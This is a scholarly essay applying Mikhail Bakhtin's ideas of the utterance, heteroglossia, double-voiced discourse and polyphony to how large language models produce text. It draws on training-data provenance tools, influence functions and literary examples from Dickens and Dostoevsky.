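# Bakhtin's Polyphony and Heteroglossia Applied to Language Models

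## Bakhtin's theory of the utterance and how language models produce text

Mikhail Bakhtin (1895–1975) was a Russian philosopher and literary critic who wrote about novels, everyday talk and ethics. His central idea was that people always speak in answer to others, and mostly in words that others have used before them. Scholars of language have turned to his work to understand what kind of thing a chatbot's reply is. A large language model, the program behind a chatbot, learned to write from an enormous quantity of text by other people, which seems much like the situation Bakhtin described.

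Several of these scholars read a model's output as a mixture of voices from its training text, with no single consciousness behind it. A voice here is a way of speaking together with the outlook and evaluation it carries. *Dialog-IA*, an article by Brazilian discourse theorists, states that the system lacks consciousness and subjectivity, that its makers built it from many human voices, and that its responses are a kind of echo of them. In *AI chatbots and the simulation of dialog*, Duque-Pereira and Moura agree that no consciousness or life story underpins a chatbot's reply, but add that all the voices pass through one algorithmic filter. *Bakhtinian Polyphony as an Epistemological Paradigm for Analyzing Authorship* concludes that without independent consciousnesses there is no author in the full sense. People with no special interest in Bakhtin hold a similar view. In *Large language models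 are cultural technologies. What might that mean?*, an essay in the newsletter Programmable Mutter, Henry Farrell recalls that he, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans argued that language models are cultural and social technologies and that it is a mistake to think of them as intelligent, autonomous agents.

This reading matters because people now have practical reasons to ask what a model believes or wants. A company that lets a model handle its email wants to know whether a model that claims to be honest will still act honestly next week. If the output is a mixture with nobody behind it, a sentence that begins "I believe" expresses no one's belief and gives little basis for predicting what the same system will do in another conversation.

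### Bakhtin's life and three of his works

Bakhtin was born in Oryol, studied in Petrograd and spent the early 1920s in the provincial towns of Nevel and Vitebsk, where he and a circle of friends met to argue about philosophy and literature. The Soviet secret police arrested him in December 1928. His first major book, a study of Dostoevsky, came out in 1929, while his case was still open. Because of his bad health, the authorities exiled him to Kazakhstan instead of sending him to a labour camp. There he worked as a bookkeeper and wrote the long essay "Discourse in the Novel" (1934–35). He later taught at a college in Saransk and remained little known until younger Soviet scholars rediscovered him in the 1960s. The revised Dostoevsky book, the version most readers know, appeared in 1963.

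Bakhtin's book on Dostoevsky is the source of "polyphony", his term for a work containing several independent consciousnesses that the author does not subordinate to one view. The word is often used more loosely. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026), for example, applies it to the many mechanisms inside a network that look from outside like a single agent. "Discourse in the Novel" is about heteroglossia, the presence of many social languages within one language. Both ideas depend on the theory of the utterance, which Bakhtin develops most fully in a later essay, "The Problem of Speech Genres" (1952–53), published in English in *Speech Genres and Other Late Essays* (1986).

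### Sentence and utterance

In Bakhtin's usage, a sentence is a unit of language, and grammar and a dictionary are enough to explain it. An utterance is a unit of speech that a speaker addresses to someone, in answer to earlier utterances and in expectation of a reply. It can be any length, so a one-word retort and a long novel are both utterances, since each has an author who starts after others have spoken and stops so that others can respond.

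Bakhtin's example is the sentence "The sun has risen." In one situation, the speaker adds that it is time to get up, and the natural answer is "Yes, it really is time." In another, the speaker adds that it is still very early and suggests more sleep, so getting dressed would express disagreement. The sentence has the same words, grammar and dictionary meaning both times, but the listener has something different to respond to. When the sentence is written on a blackboard in a grammar lesson, students can understand it but cannot agree or disagree with it, because nobody has asserted it.

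Bakhtin distinguished the utterance from the sentence by its boundaries, its completeness and the evaluation it expresses. An utterance begins and ends where the speaker changes. It is complete when the speaker has said what he or she meant to say for the moment, and the test is whether someone could now respond. Grammar cannot supply this completeness, which Bakhtin traced partly to the speaker's plan and partly to the speech genre, a relatively stable type of utterance such as the greeting, the military order or the scientific paper. Evaluation also depends on the utterance. "He died" seems sad in itself, but a speaker can say it jubilantly, and Bakhtin took this to show that the feeling belongs to the utterance rather than the sentence.

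Bakhtin called addressivity, the quality of being directed to someone, an essential property of the utterance. The addressee may be a friend in conversation, a body of specialists, an enemy or an indefinite other person. Speakers guess what the addressee already knows, will like and will object to, and they build the utterance around these guesses, so the reply they expect shapes what they say.

An utterance is also shaped by earlier speech. Bakhtin wrote that no speaker is the biblical Adam, naming things that nobody has yet discussed. Other people have already described and disputed the speaker's topic, and even a dry treatise responds to them in its emphases and tone. Dialogism is the thesis that every utterance is shaped by the words it answers and the answers it expects. The thesis also applies to single words. Speakers usually take words from other utterances, most often ones of the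 same genre, rather than from a dictionary. These words keep some of their earlier users' tone, and speakers then give them their own accent.

Bakhtin seems to contradict himself on whether words can be neutral. In "Discourse in the Novel" he wrote that no neutral words, no "nobody's" words, remain in language, but in the later "The Problem of Speech Genres" he wrote that the words of a language belong to nobody. Sandler (2012), in *Whose Words Are These Anyway?*, rejects the explanation that Bakhtin changed his mind, because the later essay contains both kinds of statement and in notes from 1961 Bakhtin again denied that neutral words exist. Sandler reads him as consistently holding that such words exist only in the linguist's abstraction, not in actual speech. Bakhtin changed his wording partly out of prudence. In the 1930s official Soviet linguistics held that language belongs to class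 ideology. After Stalin denounced that doctrine in 1950, it was safer to begin by granting that words are neutral.

This supports the first half of the reading. If Sandler is right, everything a program learns from text comes from somebody's words rather than from a neutral code. *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models* (2024) makes a similar point from quantitative linguistics. It argues that "language model" is a misnomer, since these systems model texts, and through texts human experience, and reflect a mixture of linguistic and non-linguistic phenomena.

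Bakhtin said that everyone's speech is full of other people's words, so borrowed words alone don't show that nobody is speaking. On his account, people make borrowed words their own by reworking them and using them to take a position. Whether a language model does anything of the kind depends on how it works.

### How a language model produces text

Text enters a model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next, given the tokens so far, written P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁). After "The sun has", the token "risen" might get 0.30, "set" 0.25, "been" 0.10, and thousands of others much less (the figures are invented). A sampling procedure picks one token and adds it to the text, and the network repeats the computation. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the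 tokens before it.

The probabilities come from training. Developers run the network over real text and, at each position, compare its prediction with the token that actually came next. An optimisation procedure then adjusts the network's billions of numerical parameters to lower the penalty −log P(actual next token). Training on trillions of tokens produces a base model, which continues whatever text it is given. Given the opening of a sermon, it writes more of the sermon. Given a question, it may write an answer, or it may write more questions, as if continuing an exam paper.

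*Bakhtinian Polyphony as an Epistemological Paradigm* describes this calculation and concludes that uncommon expressions end up under-represented or excluded. That doesn't follow for a base model. If the sampling procedure draws tokens in proportion to their probabilities, an expression with a probability of 2 percent appears about one time in fifty. It disappears only if the procedure always picks the most likely token, or if later training lowers its probability.

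Bakhtin wrote in a footnote that speakers have the whole utterance in view and fill it in, rather than stringing words together one after another. A language model does emit one token after another, but the computation behind each token may still take account of where the passage is going. The sampling loop settles only the order in which tokens come out, and a network that took account of what was coming would predict better. Bakhtin also noted that listeners guess the genre of an utterance from its first words and foresee its rough length and its end. Next-token prediction is a listener's skill of this sort, which the sampling loop turns into a way of producing text.

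Chatbots require a further stage of training, called post-training. Developers typically first train the base model on example conversations whose replies have the manner they want. The model then generates its own replies, which human raters, other models or automatic checks score, and developers adjust the parameters to make high-scoring kinds of reply more probable. The model still generates text through the same prediction loop. In use, the chat program formats the conversation as a transcript that marks each speaker's turn, and the model continues from the start of the assistant's turn. The recurring character in those turns, with its courtesy, its opinions about lying and its habit of offering further help, is a persona. According to one account, the persona selection model, post-training mostly selects and refines a character that the base model could already write.

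A base model's output is hardly an utterance in Bakhtin's sense. Given half a transcript, the model will go on to write both parties' lines, and no change of speakers marks where it should stop. Post-training brings the output much closer to an utterance. The model now ends its turn with a marker, the user can respond, and the wording shifts with the addressee, so a child and an oncologist who ask about tumours get different replies. The output also has a counterpart to the response that Bakhtin's speaker expects, although most of the anticipating happened during training, when raters' reactions shaped the model's probabilities.

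The speaker's plan and evaluation remain, and Bakhtin ascribed these to "individual speaking people". The argument of *Dialog-IA* is weakest here. It concludes that exchanges with a chatbot are a simulacrum of dialogue because the chatbot lacks consciousness, but it assumes that premise without arguing for it. Bakhtin described what speakers do, but he left no test for whether something is a speaker and had no need of one. He did notice how readily people supply a speaker where there is none. He complained that linguists who discuss a specimen sentence give it an intonation and an imaginary situation, and so turn it into an utterance. Users may well do the same with a chatbot's replies, which would explain why they hear a speaker whether or not there is one.

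### Three bearers of a belief

The question "Does the model believe this?" is ambiguous even if we set consciousness aside, because a belief or goal must have a bearer, something it belongs to, and there are at least three candidates. One is the trained model, the network with its fixed parameters, which may be serving a million conversations at once. Another is a persona, either the usual assistant or a character the user has asked for. The third is a single ongoing conversation, including everything in its transcript so far.

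Suppose a user in Lisbon mentions over breakfast that the sun has risen, and then asks the chatbot to play a night watchman in a story set at midnight. The watchman remarks that dawn is hours away. The user breaks off to ask whether the kitchen lamp needs to be on, and the reply is that it doesn't, since the sun is up. Does "it" believe that the sun has risen? The watchman believes the opposite. The running conversation carries the information that it has risen, and uses it to give sensible advice. The trained model has no view on the matter. Its parameters may hold plenty about sunrises in general, but nothing about this morning in Lisbon, and at the same moment it may be telling someone in Auckland to switch the lights on. ("Believe" here means only that something carries the information and lets it guide what comes next. Whether that is enough for belief proper is a further dispute.)

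Goals, like beliefs, can belong to different bearers. The watchman wants to keep thieves out and the conversation is moving towards a finished story, but neither fact shows what goals, if any, the trained model has. Saying that a model has unified beliefs or goals is therefore a strong claim, because it means that one of these bearers has beliefs or goals that fit together and guide its behaviour across contexts.

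Asking the chatbot does not resolve the difficulty. In *Does ChatGPT4 have a dialogical self?*, Matusov, Smith and Shugurova (2024) report a long exchange with GPT-4 in June and July 2023. They treated the system as a co-author and asked it whether it had positions of its own. It answered that it had no beliefs, and that the scientific, economic and political perspectives it gave on climate change only reflected perspectives in its training data. Matusov and colleagues concluded that it showed impersonal "it-positions" where a person would have "I-positions".

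GPT-4's answer is nearly the Bakhtinian reading in the first person. But it came from the assistant persona, and post-training shapes how that persona talks about itself, so it is weak evidence about the trained model. Such answers also vary across systems. In 2022 the Google engineer Blake Lemoine pressed an earlier model, LaMDA, and became convinced that it was conscious. Matusov and colleagues suspect that he found his own consciousness reflected in the chat. They had tried three times to provoke or trap GPT-4 into revealing a position, and had got only defensive denials. LaMDA and GPT-4 are different systems, so the comparison is loose, but a developer who had asked only one of them would have got a confident answer about machine belief and misjudged how strong the evidence was.

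## Heteroglossia: the social languages in training text and in output

According to GPT-4's output, the perspectives in its answers came from its training data. Researchers can examine this claim by studying what training text contains and how it influences the output, without relying on a chatbot's description of itself. Bakhtin called the many social languages in such text heteroglossia.

### What counts as heteroglossia

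In "Discourse in the Novel", published in English in *The Dialogic Imagination* (1981), Bakhtin argued that a national language is unified only as an abstract system of grammar. In use it splits by genre, profession, social group and generation. Lawyers, doctors, politicians, cadets, high-school students and trade-school students each have a language in this sense. Such a language can belong to a single family, and some last only a day because slogans and terms of abuse date quickly. Bakhtin granted that some of these languages are distinguished by subject matter and others by who speaks them, but he grouped them together because all are "specific points of view on the world", with their own objects, meanings and values.

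Linguists identify dialects by formal features, above all pronunciation, so two people can share a dialect while speaking different social languages. For example, two newspaper columnists from the same town might use the word "reform" differently, one as praise and the other as a warning. People can also share a social language across dialects, as when a Glaswegian and a Londoner read out the same safety notice. Bakhtin still connected the two, because he thought that when a group fills words with its own intentions for long enough, the habit leaves traces in shades of meaning and eventually in grammar and sound. He called these traces "sclerotic deposits" of intention, and thought that nobody could understand them without asking what the speakers had been trying to do.

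Bailey, in *Heteroglossia*, defines the term as both the simultaneous use of different kinds of signs and the tensions among those signs that come from their social history. A program that only adds nautical words to a recipe meets the first condition but not the second. Bakhtin's own illustration is a peasant who prays in Church Slavonic, sings in a second language, talks to his family in a third and dictates petitions to officials in a fourth. He moves between them without thinking or comparing them. Once he begins to look at one through another, he finds that they carry conflicting views of the world, as they did before he noticed, and that he has to choose where he stands among them.

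Heteroglossia also differs from polyphony because it doesn't require several independent consciousnesses. A social language gets its outlook from a group of people, but that outlook can appear in a text that no member of the group is writing. A single hospital form may combine the languages of law, medicine and customer service. In "Discourse in the Novel" Bakhtin even treated quarrels between individual characters as "surface upheavals" of a deeper diversity of speech. Khorev (2016), in *Bakhtin*, lists heteroglossia and polyphony in a single chain of synonyms. If the two terms are treated as synonyms, evidence that a language model reproduces many social languages becomes evidence that it contains many minds. Readers who are sure that it contains none then have a reason to deny that it reproduces outlooks at all.

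### Training text as a sample of social languages

By this definition, a base model's training text is highly heteroglot. *The Xeno Sutra* (2025) lists encyclopedia articles, news items, novels, fan fiction, blog posts, chatroom logs and scientific papers among the material. People who write fan fiction and people who write scientific papers use different vocabulary, and they also have different ideas of what is worth noticing and what counts as a good reason.

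Grieve, Bartl and colleagues (2024), in *The Sociolinguistic Foundations of Language Modeling*, explain in detail what a model learns from such a collection. They define a variety of language as a population of texts picked out by facts outside the texts: who produced them, in what situation, and when. They call a variety a dialect when the speakers' social background defines it, a register when the situation does, and a period when the date does. Dialect in this sense is broader than in Bakhtin's usage, because it includes class and ethnicity as well as region, and so it overlaps with his social languages. The criteria can be combined, so twentieth-century Scottish novels by women are a variety, and so are the speeches of one politician. Any corpus, however carelessly assembled, is a sample of the smallest variety that contains all its texts. A network that learns to predict the sample is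 therefore a model of that variety, even if its developers could not say what the variety is.

Put that way, the thesis is close to true by definition, but its predictions are informative. A model trained only on American English should have trouble with the British uses of "boot" and "underground". Further training on customer-service transcripts should make a model better at predicting such transcripts, because a narrow variety of language varies less than the broader one that contains it. Grieve and colleagues argue for these effects from linguistic theory and illustrate them with hypothetical models, so the article offers a framework for experiments but does not report any.

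Grieve and colleagues define varieties by facts about speakers and situations, whereas Bakhtin's languages are points of view. People who use the same variety can hold different views: posts on a tenants' forum form a variety, yet some of the people posting there side with landlords. Grieve and colleagues connect varieties to points of view by claiming that a society's values show in its patterns of language use, and that training on more dialects therefore brings in more viewpoints.

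The training task gives a reason to think they are right. After "They've put the rent up again, which is", the next word on the forum depends on how its users judge the rise. A network that had learned their vocabulary without their judgements would predict badly. Although a network has only what Bakhtin calls deposits to learn from, these include a record of what people praised, blamed and took for granted on millions of occasions, as well as marker words. A network can learn that pattern whether or not it has intentions of its own.

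Lakel (2025), in *From LLM to LDM*, takes the same step more boldly. Lakel proposes the name "large discourse models" because a corpus is the product of a social order, and a model trained on it reproduces genres, speaking positions and norms as well as grammar. Lakel grants that such systems don't understand as embodied people do, but thinks this leaves open the important question of whose positions they reproduce and whose they suppress. *The Deontic Gap* (2026) describes how this could show up in single words. A model that learned mainly from published books and academic papers would absorb their ways of expressing obligation, and might use "must" and "cannot" as often as people do but "have to" and "can't" too rarely. For example, "the tenant must vacate the premises by Friday" describes the same situation as "the tenant has to get out by Friday", but in the landlord's language.

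Which positions enter a corpus depends on who wrote and where. Schneier on Security's *AI Learns Language from Skewed Sources* compares training text with surviving Latin. Cicero wrote a tenth of what survives, and his works contain 70 percent of the surviving Roman uses of the word for republic, so anyone who learned Roman opinion from this sample would overestimate how much Romans cared about the republic. Models may likewise make people seem as quarrelsome in general as they are online. Training text is heteroglot, but its mix of social languages probably doesn't match that of any actual society.

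Grieve and colleagues recommend balancing the corpus to match the society it should represent. They concede that a balanced sample of English would still contain racism, because some English texts express it, and they suggest that developers could give extra weight to the varieties whose outlook society wants to encourage. Developers who did so would be ranking the social languages rather than sampling them, as Bakhtin thought churches and grammarians had always done on behalf of a single correct language.

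### A mixture of voices

A base model continues a psalm as a psalm and a petition as a petition, rather like the peasant before his languages met. Probability theory offers a compact way to write down how the context selects among them. Let c be the text so far and w a candidate for the next word, and suppose that every continuation belongs to exactly one voice v from a fixed list. Then

P(w | c) = Σᵥ P(v | c) × P(w | c, v)

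The factor P(v | c) is the weight of a voice, which is the probability, given the text so far, that this voice is writing. The weights add up to 1. The factor P(w | c, v) is the probability of the word if that voice is writing. The formula multiplies the two factors for each voice and adds the results.

Suppose the text so far is "From 1 March there will be a rent", and the list contains a landlord's letter, a post on a tenants' forum and a legal notice. This sounds most like the letter, so the letter gets the largest weight. The candidate next word is "hike", which tenants use far more than landlords or lawyers. The figures are invented.

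| Voice | Weight before | Probability of "hike" in this voice | Product | Weight after "hike" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landlord's letter | 0.6 | 0.02 | 0.012 | 0.09 |
| Tenants' forum | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.120 | 0.90 |
| Legal notice | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| Total | 1.0 | | 0.133 | 1.00 |

The model therefore writes "hike" with probability 0.133, of which the forum contributes 0.120. If the model samples "hike", the word joins the context and changes the weight of each voice. Bayes' rule divides each voice's contribution by the total, so the forum's weight rises from 0.3 to 0.120 / 0.133, or about 0.90. The text will then mostly continue as a complaint.

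Suppose the procedure picks "increase" instead, which has probability 0.8 in the letter, 0.3 on the forum and 0.9 in the notice. The products are 0.48, 0.09 and 0.09, so the forum's weight falls to about 0.14. The same opening has now led to two texts with different outlooks on the same event because of one random draw. The forum's weight after the draw is still exactly 0.3 when averaged over all the words the procedure might pick. But a single draw usually moves it up or down, and the following words tend to reinforce the change.

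This describes well how a base model can contain conflicting outlooks and still write a coherent page. It also explains why a user who phrases a question in a group's own terms may get an answer in that group's spirit. But it doesn't show that the network contains any voices. The total of 0.133 could equally have come from two moods, an angry one with weight 0.25 that gives "hike" a probability of 0.5 and a calm one with weight 0.75 that gives it about 0.01, or from a single voice with weight 1 and a probability of 0.133. The formula is an identity that holds for any way of dividing up the possibilities, so even one person's next word can be written as a mixture over moods or any other variable.

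Extra assumptions narrow the choice. If each document keeps to one voice throughout, then words that turn up together across many documents ("hike", "greedy", "no notice") help to identify the voices. Statisticians sort large collections of text by topic in a similar way. These methods find regularities in the text, but a network might reproduce those regularities without keeping a list of voices and weights. *Modelling Language* (2024), a philosophical account of language models as models of a public language, argues that researchers who treat a network as a model of a language need a "construal", an account of which features of the network correspond to which features of the language and which features to disregard. They have to work this out feature by feature, using techniques for examining the inside of the network.

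It is also unclear how many voices the list should include. A landlord might write "what some of you have chosen to call a hike", and the words would express two intentions at once, which Bakhtin calls double-voiced discourse. The formula cannot represent this unless somebody adds "landlord mocking tenants" as a fourth voice, and there is no obvious point at which to stop adding voices.

### Whether the words still belong to anyone

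The words came from people, even if the voices in the formula are only a way of describing the output. "Hike" was a tenants' word before any model wrote it. It is harder to say whether the word still belongs to anyone when a model writes it. Sandler reads Bakhtin as holding that "nobody's" words exist only in theory, and the reasons for this reading are relevant to the question.

In a rival reading, Vladimir Alpatov and Mika Lähteenmäki argue that in the 1930s Bakhtin rejected the linguist Ferdinand de Saussure's distinction between language as a system and speech as its use, but that in the 1950s he came to accept that the system exists. Sandler finds no such change. In 1924 Bakhtin already wrote that no neutral utterances exist, and on the same page he allowed linguists to study a language indifferent to values. In the mid-1960s, after the supposed change, he wrote that living speech has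 essentially no code.

Sandler's own reading goes back to Bakhtin's early ethics, which mainly contrasts theory with the deed, an act that a particular person does from a particular place in life. A map of the world correctly includes the spot where its reader is standing, but it doesn't distinguish that spot from any other. For the reader, space has a centre, and some places are home. Sandler borrows an example from Bakhtin's discussion of a Pushkin poem, in which a woman leaves the poet and travels from Odessa to Italy. Theory can represent the distance, which is the same for both of them, but not the difference between her going home and his losing her to a foreign country.

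Bakhtin objected to "theoretism", the mistake of taking what an abstraction captures for the whole of reality, but he did not object to abstraction itself. Neutral words are abstractions of this kind.

The distinction also applies to chatbots, though Sandler was not thinking of them. A trained model resembles the map because it assigns a probability to every word in every context, and no context is its own. While the parameters sit on a disk, nobody is saying "hike" to anybody, and in this sense the words in the model are nobody's. But they aren't neutral like dictionary entries, because the probabilities reflect the words that usually appear near "hike" and the annoyance that usually goes with it. In a passage that Sandler quotes, Bakhtin calls this typical expression. He says that words in actual utterances get it from the kind of utterance they usually occur in, and that they have individual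 expression as well. A model can learn typical expression from text, but individual expression requires somebody to use the word.

"Discourse in the Novel" describes words in use as "half someone else's" until a speaker makes them their own. Suppose a landlord asks a chatbot for a letter about the rent, changes "increase" to "adjustment" and sends it. The letter is the landlord's, as it would be if a secretary or a book of model letters had supplied the draft. If a tester generates the same letter and deletes it unread, nobody has made it their own, and it is like an example sentence on a blackboard.

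The case is harder when software manages the flat and writes and sends the letter without the landlord ever reading it. The tenants argue about the letter and the rent goes up, so the words are in use and, by Sandler's principle, must belong to somebody. Yet the landlord never chose "adjustment", and the tenants who made "hike" a word of complaint had no part in the letter. A court would probably say that the landlord owns the words because he set the software to work, but that would make him responsible for the letter without identifying anyone who meant its wording.

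The transcript of a conversation partly provides a user. It supplies an addressee, a history and a "here", which identify one position as the relevant one, but it doesn't show that anything is at stake for the system that writes the letter.

For Bakhtin, according to Tjupa's entry *Heteroglossia* in the Living Handbook of Narratology, a text is the unified utterance of a particular subject (in a novel, possibly a fictional one), and other people's words enter it as allies, opponents or subordinates of the subject's own. People who describe model output as a patchwork of other people's phrases often assume that Bakhtin saw all text this way. Tjupa traces this assumption to Julia Kristeva, who introduced Bakhtin to Western readers in the 1960s and credited him with the idea that any text is "a mosaic of quotations". Tjupa considers this a serious distortion. So a critic who finds only a mosaic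 in a chatbot's reply has shown that the reply falls short of Bakhtin's idea of a text, not that his theory describes it well.

### Tracing output to training text

If a model's output were literally a mosaic of quotations, someone with access to all of its training text could search for the quoted passages. Outsiders can't do this for many models because the companies keep the data private. But the Allen Institute for AI publishes the training data of its OLMo models, and *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that searches all of it for exact matches with a model's reply. For OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, the data totals 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens.

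The tool searches quickly because it uses an index of every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that follows. All occurrences of a phrase are therefore next to each other in the index, and the tool can find them without reading the whole corpus. Starting from each word of the reply, it finds the longest run of words that also occurs in the training data. It discards runs that extend past the end of a sentence or lie inside longer runs. Most of the remaining matches are uninteresting, so it keeps only the least likely ones, judged by multiplying the overall frequencies of their tokens. It keeps one run for every 20 tokens of the reply, or about 23 for a typical reply of 458 tokens, and shows up to ten source documents for each. The process takes about four and a half seconds.

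In one demonstration, Liu and colleagues had an OLMo model write a story in the style of Tolkien. The tool matched the phrase "I'm going on an adventure" to a piece of fan fiction about hobbits, but the fan presumably took the line from Peter Jackson's first *Hobbit* film. In another demonstration, the tool traced a line of arithmetic in a competition problem, the number of ways to choose four things from ten, to the post-training data. That match is just as exact, but the line carries almost no voice, since anyone who does the sum correctly writes the same thing.

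Liu and colleagues warn against reading a match as the cause of the output or as a citation for it. A model might have produced the phrase even if that document had been missing. When a language model graded the retrieved documents from 0 to 3 for relevance to the exchange, the top document averaged 1.82 and the top five averaged 1.50, so many matches had little in common with the reply beyond shared words. The highlights also don't measure how much of a reply is copied, because the tool decides in advance how many runs to keep.

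*One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applied the method to moral judgements, where a borrowed outlook would matter more than a borrowed phrase. It traced replies by OLMo-2-32B in several languages and found little verbatim overlap with the training text in any of them. Of the tokens that did match, 86 percent were in the model's intermediate reasoning, 12 percent in its explanation and about 1 percent in its decision. The reasoning is much longer than the decision, so it would contain most of the matches even if copying were equally common throughout. The split is therefore not good evidence that the model borrows its reasons but makes its own decisions. The low overall overlap is more useful because it counts against the idea that output is literally a mosaic of quotations, at least for this model and task.

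The lack of an exact match doesn't count against borrowing, because exact matching misses anything reworded. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace's ability to find the source of computer code after its variables were renamed, which doesn't change what the code does. The tool did well with passages of 7 tokens, since few of them contained a changed name. In passages longer than 15 tokens, each new name broke the match into short pieces that many unrelated programs share, and the tool scored about 30 to 45 percentage points below a rival method on how near the top of its results the true source appeared. Ordinary prose is easier to reword than code. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, adds that matching works well for memorised facts but doesn't explain how a model combined its sources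 for translation, poetry or reasoning.

Verbatim reuse is therefore a different thing from influence. Reuse is a relation between two strings, and a search can establish it. Influence is a matter of what would have happened otherwise, that is, whether the output would have been less probable if the model had not seen a given passage. Retraining a large model without each passage in turn is out of the question, so researchers estimate the answer with influence functions. For a training passage z and an output whose log probability is f, the estimate is

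influence of z = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

Here θ stands for the network's parameters and L(z, θ) for its prediction penalty on the passage. The gradient ∇L gives the direction in which the parameters would move if the passage counted for slightly more or less in training, and ∇f measures how much that movement would change the output's log probability. The matrix of second derivatives, H, describes how sharply the total training penalty rises when the parameters move, and so how far one passage can shift them. A positive result means that giving the passage more weight would have made the output more probable, which can happen even if the two share no words.

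In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse and colleagues (2023) estimated which training passages most influenced the output of models of different sizes. In one test, an AI assistant answered a hypothetical question about its own design by explaining why a proposed change would be a bad idea. For a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential passages typically shared a few tokens with this exchange but had little else to do with it. For a model with 52 billion parameters, they were on the same subject, and the top one discussed how to design the objectives of an artificial general intelligence. Passages in a different style, or even a different language, also influenced the larger models more often. These models are now old, and the estimates involve heavy approximation. Liu and colleagues chose exact matching partly because influence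 functions take too much computation to run over trillions of tokens.

This result fits badly with the picture of output as an echo of the training text. A voice combines a way of speaking with an outlook, but in the larger models a passage's subject could affect the output without its way of speaking carrying over. For example, complaints on a tenants' forum may have helped shape a sentence in a model's legal notice that contains none of the tenants' words. A phrase search would miss this influence, which might be limited to the subject. A passage can teach a model which questions come up when rents rise without conveying whose side its writer was on. Finding that influential passages share a theme with the output therefore doesn't show whether their writers' outlook also shaped it.

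## Polyphony: independent consciousnesses and the author who arranges them

Even a complete record of where a model's words came from would not show what they mean in their new setting. People often repeat someone else's words to disagree with them. A columnist who writes that the minister has once again "listened to concerns" is using the minister's phrase and mocking it, which Bakhtin called double-voiced discourse.

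### Double-voiced discourse in Dickens

Stylization and parody are both double-voiced. A novelist who tells a ghost story in the manner of a Victorian clergyman is stylizing, and uses the manner for roughly the same purpose as the clergyman would. A parodist borrows a manner and turns it against the people who use it. Bakhtin's best examples come from Dickens's *Little Dorrit*, in which London society worships the financier Mr Merdle until his business turns out to be a fraud.

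In one passage from the analysis, reprinted in English in Dentith's *Bakhtinian Thought*, Merdle comes home from his daily occupation of making the British name more respected all over the civilised world. This is the language of banquet speeches, but Dickens uses no quotation marks, so the narrator seems to be giving a plain account of Merdle's day. The narrator adds only afterwards that everybody described Merdle's business in these terms on ceremonious occasions, and that nobody knew what it was, except that it was to coin money.

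Another passage in Dickens describes a dinner and then praises the host, who is a wonderful man, a great man, a master man, "in one word, what a rich man!" Bakhtin heard in this exclamation both a chorus of admirers and the author's indignation at them. He called such a sentence a hybrid construction, because it grammatically belongs to one speaker but contains two utterances, two styles and two systems of belief. The border between them can run through a simple sentence, and a single word can belong to both, as when Dickens scornfully repeats the "wonderful" that the guests mean sincerely.

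Even a connecting word can be double-voiced. Dickens writes that the official Mr Tite Barnacle "was a buttoned-up man, and consequently a weighty one". Grammatically, the inference is the narrator's, but only people who mistake reserve for importance would draw it. Bakhtin called this pseudo-objective motivation.

Bakhtin remarked that *Little Dorrit* reads as if quotation marks throughout separated Dickens's words from society's, but that nobody could actually insert them, because the same word often belongs to both. On his account, the style of such a comic novelist consists in how he plays borrowed languages against one another and how far he stands from each at a given moment, though he seems to have no language of his own. Critics easily recognize Dickens in his mockery, even though it depends on other people's words.

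### Whose intention an ironic sentence would carry

Language models can write sentences of this form. Asked for a short news item about the opening of a car park, a model might write, "Councillor Hobday, whose nineteen years of tireless vision have now given the town eleven parking spaces, cut the ribbon himself." The praise is in the language of press releases, but eleven parking spaces are too few to justify it.

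If the user had asked for mockery, the second intention would be the user's, and the model would have carried it out as a speechwriter might. But this user asked only for a news item. The sentence may reproduce a pattern, since training text contains plenty of irony about local dignitaries, in which case the mockery belongs to journalists who had never heard of Hobday. Alternatively, the network may represent the praise as too large for the achievement, and that representation may affect the wording.

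A test could help separate these possibilities. Suppose the user adds that Hobday paid for the car park out of his own savings, so that patients could reach the surgery. A writer who meant the mockery would drop it, or redirect it at the council that had left the job to him. A system that had merely copied a pattern might keep the mocking tone. A researcher could repeat this with hundreds of invented dignitaries. If the irony appeared or disappeared depending on the facts, the model would be evaluating its target, which is a large part of what an ironist's intention does. A system that learned patterns well enough would also pass, but those patterns would then include the evaluation. The remaining difference between copying irony and meaning it would be feeling, or having something at stake.

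Irony is hard to reconcile with the view in *Dialog-IA* that a chatbot's responses are a kind of echo of human voices. An echo can't be ironic about what it repeats, even when it repeats an ironic remark. If a model uses borrowed praise to mock a new target, something in the process has separated what the praise says from how it is used. This wouldn't be evidence of several independent consciousnesses inside the model, because double-voiced discourse contains two intentions, with one subordinate to the other.

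### What polyphony requires

Dickens tells the reader what to think of Merdle, and the dinner guests never get to answer the narrator. Bakhtin believed that Dostoevsky had invented a different kind of novel, in which a character's word about himself and his world has as much weight as an author's word usually has. That word is neither a symptom of the character's personality nor a mouthpiece for the author.

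Polyphony in this sense has four conditions. The work must contain several consciousnesses, each with its own view of the world and of itself. Each must have full weight, so that a reader has to argue with it and can't merely diagnose it. They must stay unmerged, though two characters can reach the same conclusion from different lives. Finally, an author must bring the characters together and provoke them, without having the last word about any of them.

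Dostoevsky gave full weight to Ivan Karamazov's case against a world in which children suffer. He was a Christian and wanted an answer to it, yet he gave Ivan arguments that many believing readers still find hard to meet. In *Notes from Underground*, the author lacks the last word. The narrator compares his confession to the moans of a man with toothache, who adds trills and flourishes to annoy the household. He calls himself a scoundrel before anyone else can, and then waits for someone to contradict him. Bakhtin called this a word with a loophole, because the speaker can still change the final meaning of what he has said. The narrator anticipates any verdict a reader might reach and evades it. Such a speech has no natural end, so Dostoevsky closes the book with a remark that the notes went on and that "we may stop here".

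Bakhtin's polyphonic author doesn't have the last word, but he decides who meets whom and sets up the encounters in which the characters must test their ideas. His own convictions enter the dispute as one position among others. If he withdrew, the novel would be a collection of unconnected speeches.

Ivan Karamazov is a fictional character, so he is not conscious. When Bakhtin speaks of several consciousnesses in a novel, he must mean points of view depicted so fully that each character can give their own account of things and answer back. A reader can therefore check whether the characters meet Bakhtin's conditions without knowing what the writer felt, or whether the writer felt anything. The condition on the author is different, because Bakhtin assumed that an author was a person.

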